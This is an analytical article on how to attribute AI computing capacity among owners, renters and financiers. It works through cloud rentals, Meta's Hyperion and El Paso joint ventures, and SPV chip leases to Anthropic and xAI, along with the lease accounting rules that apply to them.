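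The same clause lets the customers leave, so the headline totals overstate what they have promised to pay. Cape Fear Advisors makes this point by separating each contract's full-term total from the part the customer cannot cancel. Google's earliest exit by ordinary notice is around the end of March 2027. Six months at the full fee comes to about $5.5 billion, less than a fifth of the $30 billion headline total. If Google left, the ownership figure would not change. SpaceX would still have the chips and would need another customer or a use of its own for them.

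### Whether the chips arrived

SpaceX's revenue is good evidence that the chips Anthropic rented from it were running, which a signed contract alone doesn't prove. SpaceX took in $14.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of that, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). That is about $5.0 billion. Three months at the original fee would have been only $3.75 billion, so SpaceX had probably delivered everything in the first contract and part of the expansion by the end of September.

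The sites' growth is consistent with this. SpaceX had about 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity in March 2026, and Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports 1.7 gigawatts on September 30.

There is less evidence about Google's chips. SpaceX had until September 30 to deliver them, plus a one-month grace period. After that, Google could cancel, or keep the chips that had arrived and pay proportionally less. In October, Khaleej Times listed Google among SpaceX's sources of rental income. Business Today later put Google's payments at around $920 million a month. That is the full fee and would imply full delivery, but the figure could come from the contract, so it's weak evidence that all 110,000 chips arrived on time. Reflection's contract gave it immediate access to chips, and Khaleej Times listed it as a source of revenue too.

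### Chips that pass through several companies

Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. It is CoreWeave's main customer. One unnamed buyer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. If CoreWeave earns the same revenue per H100e from every customer, Microsoft was renting about 350,000 of the 781,000 H100e that CoreWeave had running at the start of that quarter.

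The chips that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave count toward CoreWeave's total. Treating everything Microsoft offers its customers as Microsoft's fleet would count these chips twice and overstate Microsoft's total by about 10%. OpenAI rents from Microsoft and also directly from CoreWeave, so a chip in a CoreWeave data center could reach OpenAI by either route. If OpenAI rents the chip through Microsoft, all three companies could describe it as part of their capacity.

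Nvidia also rents back some of the chips it has sold to cloud companies. The world total already includes these chips from their original sale, so the rentals don't add to it. Anyone who attributed the rented chips to Nvidia would have to subtract them from the cloud companies' totals.

Meta, another large owner, signed or reportedly signed contracts in 2025 with Google ($10 billion), CoreWeave ($14.2 billion), Oracle ($20 billion) and Nebius ($3 billion), worth $7 billion or $8 billion a year together. Little of this capacity was available by the end of that year. Epoch AI's median estimate is 91,000 H100e, with a 25% chance that there was none. At the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta, about $1.34 an hour per H100e, $7 billion a year would eventually pay for about 600,000 H100e, a quarter of what Meta owned at the end of 2025. All the rented capacity belongs to companies that the ownership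 data covers, although Nebius's share is in "Other".

SpaceX has both rented out capacity and rented it from others. xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle in 2024, and it may still be renting them. Some providers also lease their chips from another owner. Funds of the investment firm Valor buy chips and lease them to xAI, and SpaceX in turn rents out capacity at the Colossus sites.

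One equation keeps such chains in order:

capacity a company uses = capacity it owns and runs − capacity it rents out + capacity it rents from others

Each rental is subtracted from the provider's compute and added to the tenant's, so the total used across all companies equals the total running. Adding rented compute to the tenant's total without subtracting it from the provider's counts it twice. In mid-2026, for instance, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, and Anthropic's first contract was for about 516,000 of them. Adding the two figures gives 1.9 million H100e, over half a million more than SpaceX had.

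Subtracting the wrong amount of rented capacity also leads to errors. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.1 million H100e left for its own lab in mid-2026. That estimate subtracts only Colossus 1, but Epoch says Anthropic may also have been using part of Colossus 2. If SpaceX had already delivered all 325,000 GPUs by then, its own lab would have had closer to 0.9 million H100e.

### How other trackers treat tenants

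Like Epoch AI's ownership data, the Compute Index from Air Street Press does not show who rents capacity. Its July 2026 edition still listed Colossus 1, with 200,000 Hopper chips, under xAI, although Anthropic had by then rented the whole site.

The index assigns each cluster to an "owner/operator", a slightly looser label than "owner" because the owner and operator can be different companies, as they are at Stargate Abilene. The index differs more in coverage. Air Street Press counts about 461,000 Hopper chips in use worldwide, little more than a tenth of the 4 million that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Colossus 1 alone accounts for 43% of the index's count. The index's policy is not to guess at the size of cloud fleets that companies keep private, so it is a poor guide to the hyperscalers' share, though it is useful for checking individual sites.

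The index has a separate chart of the power capacity that labs have contracted for. It lists 26 gigawatts for OpenAI and 6 for Anthropic, counting only deals whose size the companies disclosed in gigawatts. According to Air Street Press, Anthropic's figure is too low because the chart leaves out much of its Trainium and TPU capacity. These numbers can't be added to the cluster counts, because a contracted gigawatt may belong to a cluster that is already on the owners' list or to one that nobody has built. OpenAI used only about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

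Researchers can use Epoch AI's database of data centers to total the same sites by chip owner or by user. Epoch AI's estimates of usage by company cover only five AI developers and exclude chips that the developers' parent companies rent to others. When SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, the capacity moves from one of the five to another. When it rents chips to Reflection, which is not among the five, the capacity is no longer counted in their combined total, although the chips are still running at Colossus 2.

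## Data centers owned through joint ventures

Outside investors own most of Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture in which funds of the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. The venture pays for the buildings, but Meta appears to be buying the chips itself, so its 20% stake almost certainly understates its share of the chips in what may become one of the world's largest clusters.

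### The terms at Hyperion

The partners agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes. The money pays for the buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and connectivity infrastructure. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. If $7 billion buys 80% of the venture, Meta's 20% is worth $1.75 billion, close to the $1.83 billion at which Meta carried its stake at the end of 2025.

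Bond investors supply most of the money on Blue Owl's side. Beignet Investor, the holding company for Blue Owl's 80% stake, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. The investment firm PIMCO bought some of them, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion worth, according to Fortune (2025). The bond total exceeds Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the development costs, and the extra money presumably goes toward interest and other costs in the years before Meta pays rent.

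Meta will lease the whole campus starting in 2029. Each lease has an initial term of four years, which Meta can extend to a total of 20 years. Meta has committed to about $12.3 billion of rent for the initial terms, or $3.1 billion a year. It also manages the construction and the property for the venture.

### Who owns the chips

Meta's description of what the $27 billion covers includes no chips or servers, and the leases give Meta the right to use "properties" on the campus. Servers and networking would also cost far more than the venture's entire budget. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 megawatts of power for computing equipment, and at $26 billion per gigawatt, that equipment would cost about $42 billion.

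The rent is also too low to include the chips. If $42 billion of hardware loses its value over six years, it loses about $7 billion a year, more than twice Meta's annual rent for the campus. Meta normally buys its own hardware, and had $106 billion of servers and network equipment on its books in March 2026, before depreciation.

Epoch AI lists Meta as both the owner and the user of Hyperion's chips. It projects about 4.1 million H100e there in early 2028, 1.8 times Meta's whole fleet at the end of 2025. No chips were running at the site when Epoch AI updated its entry in September 2026. Meta's leases don't begin until 2029, so the projected date may be too early unless Meta installs servers before then.

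Meta could still finance the chips separately. Some special-purpose vehicles own chips, and Epoch AI describes one that buys TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic. But nothing in the Hyperion venture's terms suggests such an arrangement.

Epoch AI's FAQ gives Hyperion as an example of computing capacity that outside investors will co-own. On the evidence above, they co-own the campus but not the chips. Epoch AI's rule of counting such chips as the technology company's therefore matches legal ownership. Splitting the projected capacity 80/20 would instead attribute 3.3 million H100e to Blue Owl's funds, nearly as much as Microsoft owned at the end of 2025.

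### The residual value guarantee

Meta's committed rent is less than half of what Beignet borrowed. Initial leases on data centers used to run for 10 to 15 years, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Tenants have pushed for shorter terms because chips may become obsolete quickly and AI may not be profitable. Short terms are a problem for lenders because rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant can decline, according to *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) by Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Hyperion financing.

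Meta solved this problem with a residual value guarantee that covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, its maximum payment is:

payment = guaranteed value − fair value at that time (or zero, if the property is worth more than the guaranteed value)

The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. Suppose it has fallen to $22 billion when Meta leaves. Meta would then pay up to $7 billion if the campus were worth $15 billion, and nothing if it were worth $25 billion.

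The initial guarantee is slightly larger than the bond issue, so it gives bondholders substantial protection if Meta leaves early. Lenders competed for the deal largely because of the guarantee, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). S&P rated the debt A+ and explained why in *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. Clifford Chance puts Hyperion among the deals in which the bond's rating tracks the tenant's credit.

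Meta put its maximum exposure to loss from the venture at $45.95 billion at the end of 2025 and $45.99 billion three months later. The later figure breaks down roughly as follows:

| Part of Meta's maximum exposure, March 31, 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of its 20% stake | $2.4 billion |
| Rent for the initial lease terms | $12.3 billion |
| Maximum payment under the guarantee | about $28 billion |
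| Future contributions to the venture (the remainder) | about $3.3 billion |
| Total | $46.0 billion |

The remainder is plausible, since Meta's 20% share of the development costs is $5.4 billion and it had already invested about $2.4 billion. The total is a worst case in which the campus becomes worthless while the guarantee is still at its maximum. It also includes the rent Meta pays for four years' use of the buildings. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not consider a payment under it probable.

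### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

The venture is a variable interest entity, so US accounting rules require Meta to consolidate it if Meta is its "primary beneficiary". Meta would need both the power to direct the venture's most important activities and significant exposure to its losses or benefits. The test has no numerical threshold, so it relies heavily on judgment.

Meta's potential losses are significant, so its case for leaving the venture's assets and debts off its balance sheet, as it does, depends on not having the power to direct the venture's most important activities. Meta says it does not have that power. It builds and manages the campus, but it concluded that decisions about "remarketing" the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties, affect the venture's performance more.

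The short lease supports this argument, because the venture may need new tenants as early as 2033. If Meta had committed to 20 years of rent instead of four, the choice of the next tenant would matter little today.

The guarantee weakens it. In the example above, if the campus's value fell from $25 billion to $15 billion, Meta's payment could cover $7 billion of the $10 billion loss. The venture would therefore lose less if the search for new tenants went badly while the guarantee lasts. Meta says its analysis accounted for expected payments under the guarantee, but it has not published the calculation.

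### The auditor and the critics

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but listed it as a "critical audit matter", a label for especially difficult or subjective audit judgments. EY said it was especially challenging to audit which activities matter most and whether Meta has the power to direct them. The Wall Street Journal called this a red flag. In *Beyond the hype*, deepquarry and McKenna, who write accounting newsletters, caution against that reading. Auditing standards don't link the label to questionable accounting, and EY never described Meta's treatment as aggressive.

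Other critics object to keeping the project off Meta's balance sheet. The Journal's columnist Jonathan Weil argued in November 2025 that some of Meta's assumptions were implausible for a project so large and closely tailored to Meta's needs. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in January, senators told the Treasury secretary that the structure "conceals the company's true financial condition". IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), a commentary in the same trade publication, questioned how the project could be off Meta's balance sheet when Meta bears so much of the risk.

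The two largest rating agencies also disagree. David Gonzales of Moody's told IFR that the accounting under current rules is "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Under those rules, a company counts future renewals only if they are reasonably certain, and a guarantee only if the company will probably have to pay. Moody's said it might therefore add such obligations to a company's debt in its own analysis.

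S&P, which Beignet hired to rate the bonds, agreed with Meta. It acknowledged that a site's importance to a company is normally a reason to consolidate, but concluded that Meta has enough freedom to leave. S&P also does not count the guarantee as Meta's debt, because an independent appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether Meta could realistically leave the campus. Moving out of a campus with $42 billion of hardware would be expensive in the first year or two. After four years, Meta would probably want to replace many of the chips anyway, and could install the new ones elsewhere. Meta says the venture gives it "strategic optionality and flexibility" to meet future needs as AI develops, but that flexibility is worth less if Meta has no comparable site to move to.

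Regulators have not publicly objected to Meta's accounting. A member of the accounting staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in December 2025 that data center deals may raise consolidation questions that need careful evaluation. In July 2026 a securities lawyer requested SEC records on Meta's accounting for its ventures with Blue Owl, according to Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta*. The request did not allege wrongdoing and was still pending as of that report.

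If Meta had to consolidate the venture, it would add buildings and cooling equipment to its balance sheet, but the number of chips it owns would stay the same.

### El Paso

Meta used almost the same structure for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. In July, Meta (2026) announced this venture with funds managed by BlackRock. The Next Web's *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture* (2026) reported that Meta would "lease it back". That phrase makes the deal sound like a sale and leaseback, in which a company sells a finished asset and rents it from the buyer.

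Meta agreed to contribute land and unfinished construction worth about $2.3 billion, or 16% of the planned cost, to the joint venture. In return, it was to receive about $1 billion and keep 20% of the venture. Most of what Meta will rent had not been built when it made the deal.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the other 80% | Funds of Blue Owl | Funds of BlackRock |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
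| Bonds | $27.3 billion | about $12.5 billion |
| Initial guaranteed value | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
| Lease | 4 years, extendable to 20 | 4 years, extendable to 20 |
| Expected start | 2029 (leases) | 2028 (first capacity) |

The law firm Milbank (2026), which advised the banks on the El Paso bonds, put the bonds' total at $12.6 billion. In both deals, the initial guarantee is slightly larger than the debt, which suggests the partners sized the guarantee to protect lenders, although Meta doesn't give this as the reason.

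The El Paso budget likewise covers only the buildings and long-lived infrastructure. By Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of servers and networking would cost another $26 billion, nearly twice the venture's budget. Meta will be the first and only occupant, so it will probably own the chips here too.

Meta's announcement also describes El Paso as an investment of over $10 billion "from Meta", but Meta's 20% share of the development costs is $2.8 billion. The larger figure may include servers or may predate the venture, so it isn't a good guide to ownership.

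More ventures of this kind may follow. In March 2026 Meta approved a plan to contribute data center assets worth $1.48 billion to a third party for joint development. Meta did not name the site, but it may be El Paso, since the value of the assets there would have risen as construction continued.

### Stargate Abilene

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Crusoe and funds managed by Blue Owl co-own the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. As far as Epoch AI knows, OpenAI owns no part of the site.

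The name "Stargate" adds to the confusion about who owns the Abilene data center. OpenAI and its partners announced a joint venture called Stargate in January 2025, but Epoch AI knows of no stake that the venture holds in Abilene, and described the venture as largely defunct by early 2026.

Oracle's chips are a separate and probably larger expense. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia GB200s for the site. Epoch AI considers this too high for that number of chips, because a GB200 typically costs less than $50,000 including its share of the rack and networking, which implies a total of about $20 billion. The $40 billion may include a later expansion or other equipment.

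Blue Owl's funds therefore co-own the buildings at both Abilene and Hyperion, but we attribute the chips to the companies that buy them. Abilene's chips count for Oracle, and Hyperion's will count for Meta. When we count by user instead, Abilene's capacity counts for OpenAI, while Hyperion's still counts for Meta.

### One campus counted four ways

In a hypothetical example, a joint venture owns the buildings on a data center campus whose chips total 1 million H100e. Gannet, an investment fund, owns 80% of the venture and decides who rents the campus next and when to sell it. Tern, a technology company, owns the other 20% of the venture and leases the whole campus from it. Tern rents 300,000 H100e to Plover, an AI lab, and uses the rest itself.

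The count depends on whether Tern or the venture buys the chips:

| Method | Tern buys the chips | The venture buys the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip title | Tern: 1,000,000 | The venture: 1,000,000 |
| Equity share | Tern: 1,000,000 | Gannet: 800,000; Tern: 200,000 |
| Consolidation | Tern: 1,000,000 | Gannet: 1,000,000 |
| Use | Tern: 700,000; Plover: 300,000 | Tern: 700,000; Plover: 300,000 |

If Tern buys the chips, as Meta probably will at Hyperion, the first three methods give the same answer because the venture has no chips to divide or consolidate. If the venture buys them, each method gives a different answer, and each is useful for a different purpose.

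Counting chips by legal owner gives a reliable world total, because each chip has only one. The count is less useful for ranking companies if many of the owners are special-purpose vehicles (SPVs).

**Equity share** shows who gains or loses when the value of the chips changes. The shares add up to 100%, so this method doesn't count any chips twice. It is less informative about strategy, because a fund with 80% of the equity may have no AI models to run. Equity is also a poor measure of who paid. If lenders provided 90% of the money, Gannet's 80% stake would represent only 8% of the total cost. The method is hard to apply because the investors in most data centers are not publicly known.

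**Consolidation** is the right method for comparing chips with a company's reported assets and debts, but a poor one for tracking computing power over time, because changing one clause can take the whole fleet off a company's accounts, as in the Redwater example.

Attributing chips by **use** shows how much computing power Tern and Plover have for their own work today, but not who will have the chips when Plover's contract ends.

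Epoch AI's rule gives Tern all 1 million H100e in both cases. In the second case, this differs from the results of all four methods, though it is closest to the result of attributing chips by use. The rule is a reasonable shortcut if Tern keeps renewing its lease, but it gives Tern too much if Tern can leave after four years and Gannet can rent the chips to someone else.

In May 2026, Google and the private equity firm Blackstone announced a venture to build infrastructure around Google's TPUs, with an initial $5 billion of equity from Blackstone. It plans to offer 500 megawatts of computing capacity from 2027, which would be roughly 290,000 chips, or 680,000 H100e, at about 1,700 watts per TPUv7. If the venture buys the TPUs, two of Epoch AI's rules would conflict. Epoch AI would attribute the chips to Google under its rule for co-owned data centers, but to the venture, as the company renting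 them out, under its rule for rented capacity.

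## Chips bought by a financing company and leased to a lab

Anthropic and xAI have signed deals in which outside investors own the chips through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which borrows money, buys the chips and leases all of them to one lab. The SPV would count as the owner under Epoch AI's rule for rented capacity, but the lab would under Epoch's rule for co-owned hardware, which disregards outside investors. These deals differ from the one for the Hyperion data center, where outside investors own most of the buildings but Meta appears to be buying the chips.

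The deals follow roughly the same steps:

1. The lab agrees to lease a particular set of servers for several years.
2. Investors promise the SPV loans and a little equity, because they expect the lease payments to repay them.
3. The SPV buys the servers as they arrive and takes title to them.
4. The lab runs its models on the servers and pays rent. The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans.
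5. If the lab stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the servers. They may also have a backstop, a third party's promise to cover some of their losses.

Lenders can judge such an SPV fairly easily because it has one kind of asset, one customer and no other business. The lab gets chips it could not have paid for upfront. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

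### AI XPV Platform

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, set up the AI XPV Platform in June 2026 with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The platform's first deal, worth about $35 billion, pays for more than 1 gigawatt of computing systems for Anthropic at sites run by the neocloud Fluidstack, as Apollo (2026) announced. Apollo's Atlas SP Partners unit created the special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that buys the chips, according to Quartz (2026).

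The SPV has $34.5 billion of committed debt in three tranches, or groups of loans with different claims on its money. *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户* (李) cites a Financial Times report that Atlas SP also put in $800 million of equity and effectively owns the SPV.

| Source of money | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 tranche (senior) | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
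| A2 tranche (senior) | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B tranche (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Equity from Atlas SP | $0.8 billion | None | No |

The owner of the SPV therefore provided only about 2% of the money. Banks bought the A1 notes. The buyers of the A2 notes included Athene, Apollo's insurance company, so Apollo's businesses both own the SPV and lend to it. Investors other than the lead lenders took about half of the total debt, according to Quartz.

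The lenders pay out the money in stages. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) describes the capital as committed, with payments scheduled over several years. Epoch AI expects about 16 payments as the racks arrive, totaling around $24 billion by summer 2027. Paying in stages keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment the lenders could sell.

Anthropic leases the racks for five years. If it defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the racks to be sold. If Broadcom takes over the lease, it would owe the rent and would presumably look for another user. If the racks are sold, the proceeds go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom covers any amount they are still owed.

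Suppose the SPV still owes $20 billion on the senior tranches and $4 billion on the junior one when Anthropic stops paying. If the racks sell for $12 billion, the senior lenders get all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $8 billion, and the junior lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for $22 billion, the sale repays the senior lenders in full, Broadcom pays nothing, and the junior lenders get $2 billion, half of what they were owed.

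Broadcom can owe at most $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of senior debt. The difference may never matter, because Anthropic will probably have repaid some of the debt before the SPV borrows the last of it.

The A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points below the B lenders' rate, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit on what the backstop is worth, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

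Google designed the TPUs and backs some of the rent on the buildings that will house them. As far as the published terms show, it neither owns the racks nor lends money to the SPV.

### The $63 billion transaction

On October 26, 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a larger deal of the same kind. A new SPV will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027, according to the announcement on Investing News Network, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*.

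This financing has a "first lien" portion, which has the first claim on the SPV's assets, and a "second lien" portion, which ranks behind it. Broadcom is backing an amount equal to the first lien portion, about $43.5 billion or 69% of the total, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). That leaves about $19.5 billion, or 31%, without Broadcom's support. In the June deal, 13% of the debt had no backstop. Either investors had become more willing to rely on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips, or Broadcom had become less willing to backstop the debt.

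Broadcom had reason to limit its promises. The two backstops total up to $72.5 billion, although they will probably not both reach their maximum at the same time. The rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would grow if it supported several such deals in a short period.

The number of chips is hard to work out from the price. At the June deal's price of about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 gigawatts. That is about half of the 3.5 gigawatts that Anthropic will, in Broadcom's words, "access through Broadcom" from 2027, according to CRN's April article *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. But the chips supplied from 2027 will be newer TPUs, with a different price and speed.

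Anthropic has also committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Broadcom, or a partner it chooses, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the lease commitment, through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. Broadcom could then be selling the chips, giving the SPV's lenders a guarantee and lending Anthropic part of the rent, without owning any of the racks.

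### How American accounting classifies leases

In the United States, accountants use the Financial Accounting Standards Board's lease standard, Topic 842, to judge how closely a customer's position resembles an owner's.

It separates leases from service contracts in almost the same way as the international test described earlier, by whether the customer controls the use of an identified asset. Anthropic's five-year deal with AI XPV looks like a lease, because the SPV buys particular racks for Anthropic and has no others to substitute.

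American accountants then divide leases into two classes. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five conditions when it begins:

- Ownership passes to the customer by the end of the lease.
- The customer has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life. Companies may treat 75% as the threshold.
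- The present value of the payments, plus any residual value that the customer guarantees, is at least substantially all of what the asset is worth. Companies may treat 90% as the threshold.
- The asset is so specialized that its owner would have no other use for it afterwards.

Any other lease is an operating lease. The two are treated differently because a customer with a finance lease has more or less bought the asset with borrowed money, while one with an operating lease is only renting it.

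Suppose an SPV pays $10 billion for racks and a lab rents them for five years. At an interest rate of 6%, five payments of $2.4 billion at the end of each year have a present value of about $10.1 billion. That is more than 90% of the price, so this is a finance lease. If the payments were $1.8 billion a year, their present value would be about $7.6 billion, and the lease would be an operating lease if it met none of the other four conditions for a finance lease.

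Finance leases and operating leases both put an asset and a debt-like liability on the customer's balance sheet, but the customer reports their expenses differently. In 2025, SpaceX reported $330 million of amortization and $317 million of interest on its finance leases, and a single expense of $475 million on its ordinary operating leases.

### How Anthropic's leases might appear in its accounts

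If the racks last six years, as Epoch AI assumes for the chips at Colossus 1, a five-year lease covers 83% of their life. AI XPV's lease would then be a finance lease for Anthropic. To bring that share below 75%, Anthropic would have to show that the racks will last more than six years and eight months.

The present value condition is harder to judge without knowing the rent. Lease payments that repay nearly all of the SPV's debt with interest would exceed the 90% threshold. But Broadcom's backstop does not count in Anthropic's calculation, because only a guarantee from the customer counts. The parties could therefore set the rent low enough to stay under the threshold and let lenders rely on Broadcom for the rest of their repayment.

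Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an attempt in June to reconstruct the prospectus before its publication, repeated reports that the AI XPV deal was meant to be off the balance sheet. This is weak evidence, and "off the balance sheet" is ambiguous. Anthropic could avoid reporting the SPV's debt if it does not have to consolidate the SPV. But it would have to record a five-year lease, whether operating or finance, once the racks were available to it. Until then, a company usually discloses the commitment in a note. SpaceX's lease liabilities at the end of 2025, for example, excluded $1.6 billion of operating leases that it had signed but that had not begun.

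AI XPV's racks arrive in stages, so Anthropic's reported lease liabilities should also grow in stages. An estimate of Anthropic's fleet in 2026 based on its balance sheet would leave out the racks still to come, while one based on the $125.2 billion commitment would include chips that Broadcom has not yet delivered.

Anthropic's contract for capacity at Colossus might look quite different in its accounts, even though Anthropic has the use of a whole site there. SpaceX calls the agreements cloud services agreements, but the name does not determine whether they contain a lease. Even if they do, the lease may be short enough for Anthropic to keep it off its balance sheet, because either party will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice.

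### Valor and xAI

Valor Compute Infrastructure, a vehicle of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, buys Nvidia chips and leases them to xAI for Colossus 2. CTC, an xAI subsidiary, signed the first lease in October 2025 and two more in January and April 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*. The three leases commit CTC to pay close to $20 billion, though World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* puts the total at more than $20 billion.

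The company that sells the chips provides the backstop for the lenders behind AI XPV, whereas Valor relies on the tenant's parent. SpaceX reported that X.AI Corp. guarantees some of CTC's obligations, and Roytburg writes that SpaceX itself guarantees the payments.

SpaceX's accounts treat the deal as a loan. In November 2025, CTC completed a "sale-leaseback" of AI infrastructure with Valor, selling the equipment and renting it back. US accounting rules count this as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the equipment, which it does not if the seller's new lease is a finance lease. The sale then "fails", and the seller keeps the equipment on its books and records the buyer's cash as debt.

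SpaceX gave this reason for recording about $4.5 billion of debt at the end of 2025, with $455 million due within a year and $4,052 million due later. Roytburg gives an undated figure of $9 billion, which probably includes the January lease. Roytburg also writes that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, refused to accept the deals as leases and forced the company to record the debt. SpaceX explains the treatment in its note on the debt but doesn't mention any such dispute, so the claim about PwC is best read as Fortune's interpretation.

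The debt gives a rough idea of how many chips Valor bought in the first deal. Valor's entities collected about $885 million from the leases in 2025, and SpaceX recorded $66 million of interest to related parties that year. If the rest of the payments reduced the debt, the original amount was:

$4.51 billion + $0.89 billion − $0.07 billion ≈ $5.3 billion

A Blackwell GPU costs about $50,000, including its share of the rack and networking, so $5.3 billion buys about 107,000 GPUs, or 270,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). xAI had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, of which roughly 270,000 were outside Colossus 1. Valor may therefore have legally owned most of the chips then at Colossus 2.

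This estimate could easily be off by a third. CTC may have sold Valor other equipment as well as GPUs, and some of the GPUs may not have been running by December. The price may also have differed from the market price, because Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that SpaceX had left out its usual assurance that the terms were as good as an outsider would have offered.

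Counting chips by legal title would cut xAI's total at the end of 2025 by about half, from 550,000 H100e to 280,000, if the estimate is right. Following SpaceX's accounts would leave the total at 550,000, because SpaceX still reports the equipment as its own.

### Whether a lessee should count as an owner

SpaceX's accounts offer a better reason than simplicity for assigning all of Colossus 2 to xAI, as Epoch AI does. Under American accounting rules, Valor's purchase did not count as a purchase, at least for the equipment in the November deal. According to World Auto Forum, SpaceX applied this treatment to some of the Valor transactions, so this reason may not apply to every chip at the site.

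In April 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy TPUs directly from Broadcom and to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made that year. Anthropic had placed $21 billion of orders. Two months later the companies announced AI XPV, and in August Epoch AI described the SPV, rather than Anthropic, as the owner of the racks. Anthropic would use the chips in either case.

Neither of Epoch AI's rules fits this case well. Strictly speaking, the rule for co-owned hardware doesn't apply, because Anthropic has no reported stake in the SPV. The rule for rented capacity does apply, but Epoch AI justifies it on the grounds that cloud companies run large fleets and move chips between customers. AI XPV cannot move its chips to another customer while Anthropic keeps paying.

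If Anthropic had borrowed the $34.5 billion itself, bought the racks and pledged them to the same lenders, the chips would count for Anthropic under Epoch AI's rule for collateral. Anthropic would be using the same racks and paying the same investors over the same five years as under the lease. It would be odd to remove 1.4 million H100e from its total because a separate company owes the debt and holds the title.

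Anthropic's obligations also look more like a borrower's than a cloud customer's. Reuters reports that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately, while a customer that can give 90 days' notice has no comparable obligation.

There are also good arguments against treating Anthropic as the owner of the racks. Anthropic cannot sell them or borrow against them, and it must return them after five years unless the lease includes an option to buy. If it defaults before then, Broadcom decides what happens to them. A borrower who owned the racks could also lose them in a default, but would keep them after repaying the loan.

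If lessees count as owners, much of the cloud industry's compute could also be attributed to its customers. For example, Anthropic probably uses nearly all of Amazon's Project Rainier, under an agreement that runs until 2036. If a five-year lease with AI XPV makes Anthropic an owner, a decade-long agreement with Amazon would seem to do the same.

The best answer, I think, is that Amazon is a real alternative owner and AI XPV is not.

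Amazon designed the Rainier chips, runs them alongside a much larger fleet, and could give them to other customers or use them itself. An SPV set up to hold one lab's racks isn't intended to do either. One workable rule would be to count chips for the lessee if the lease covers most of their useful life and the legal owner has no computing business of its own. AI XPV's racks would then count for Anthropic, and Valor's chips would count for xAI if Valor's leases are long enough. Rainier would still count for Amazon, and Colossus 1 for SpaceX.

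Like any rule based on contract length, this one depends on terms that are mostly secret. A simpler option is to give the SPV its own line in the data and name the lessee beside it, so readers can reassign the chips if they prefer another rule.

### Who gets the 1.4 million H100e

Epoch AI assumes that a TPUv7 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of the servers and networking. One gigawatt therefore supports:

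1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,700 watts per chip ≈ 590,000 chips

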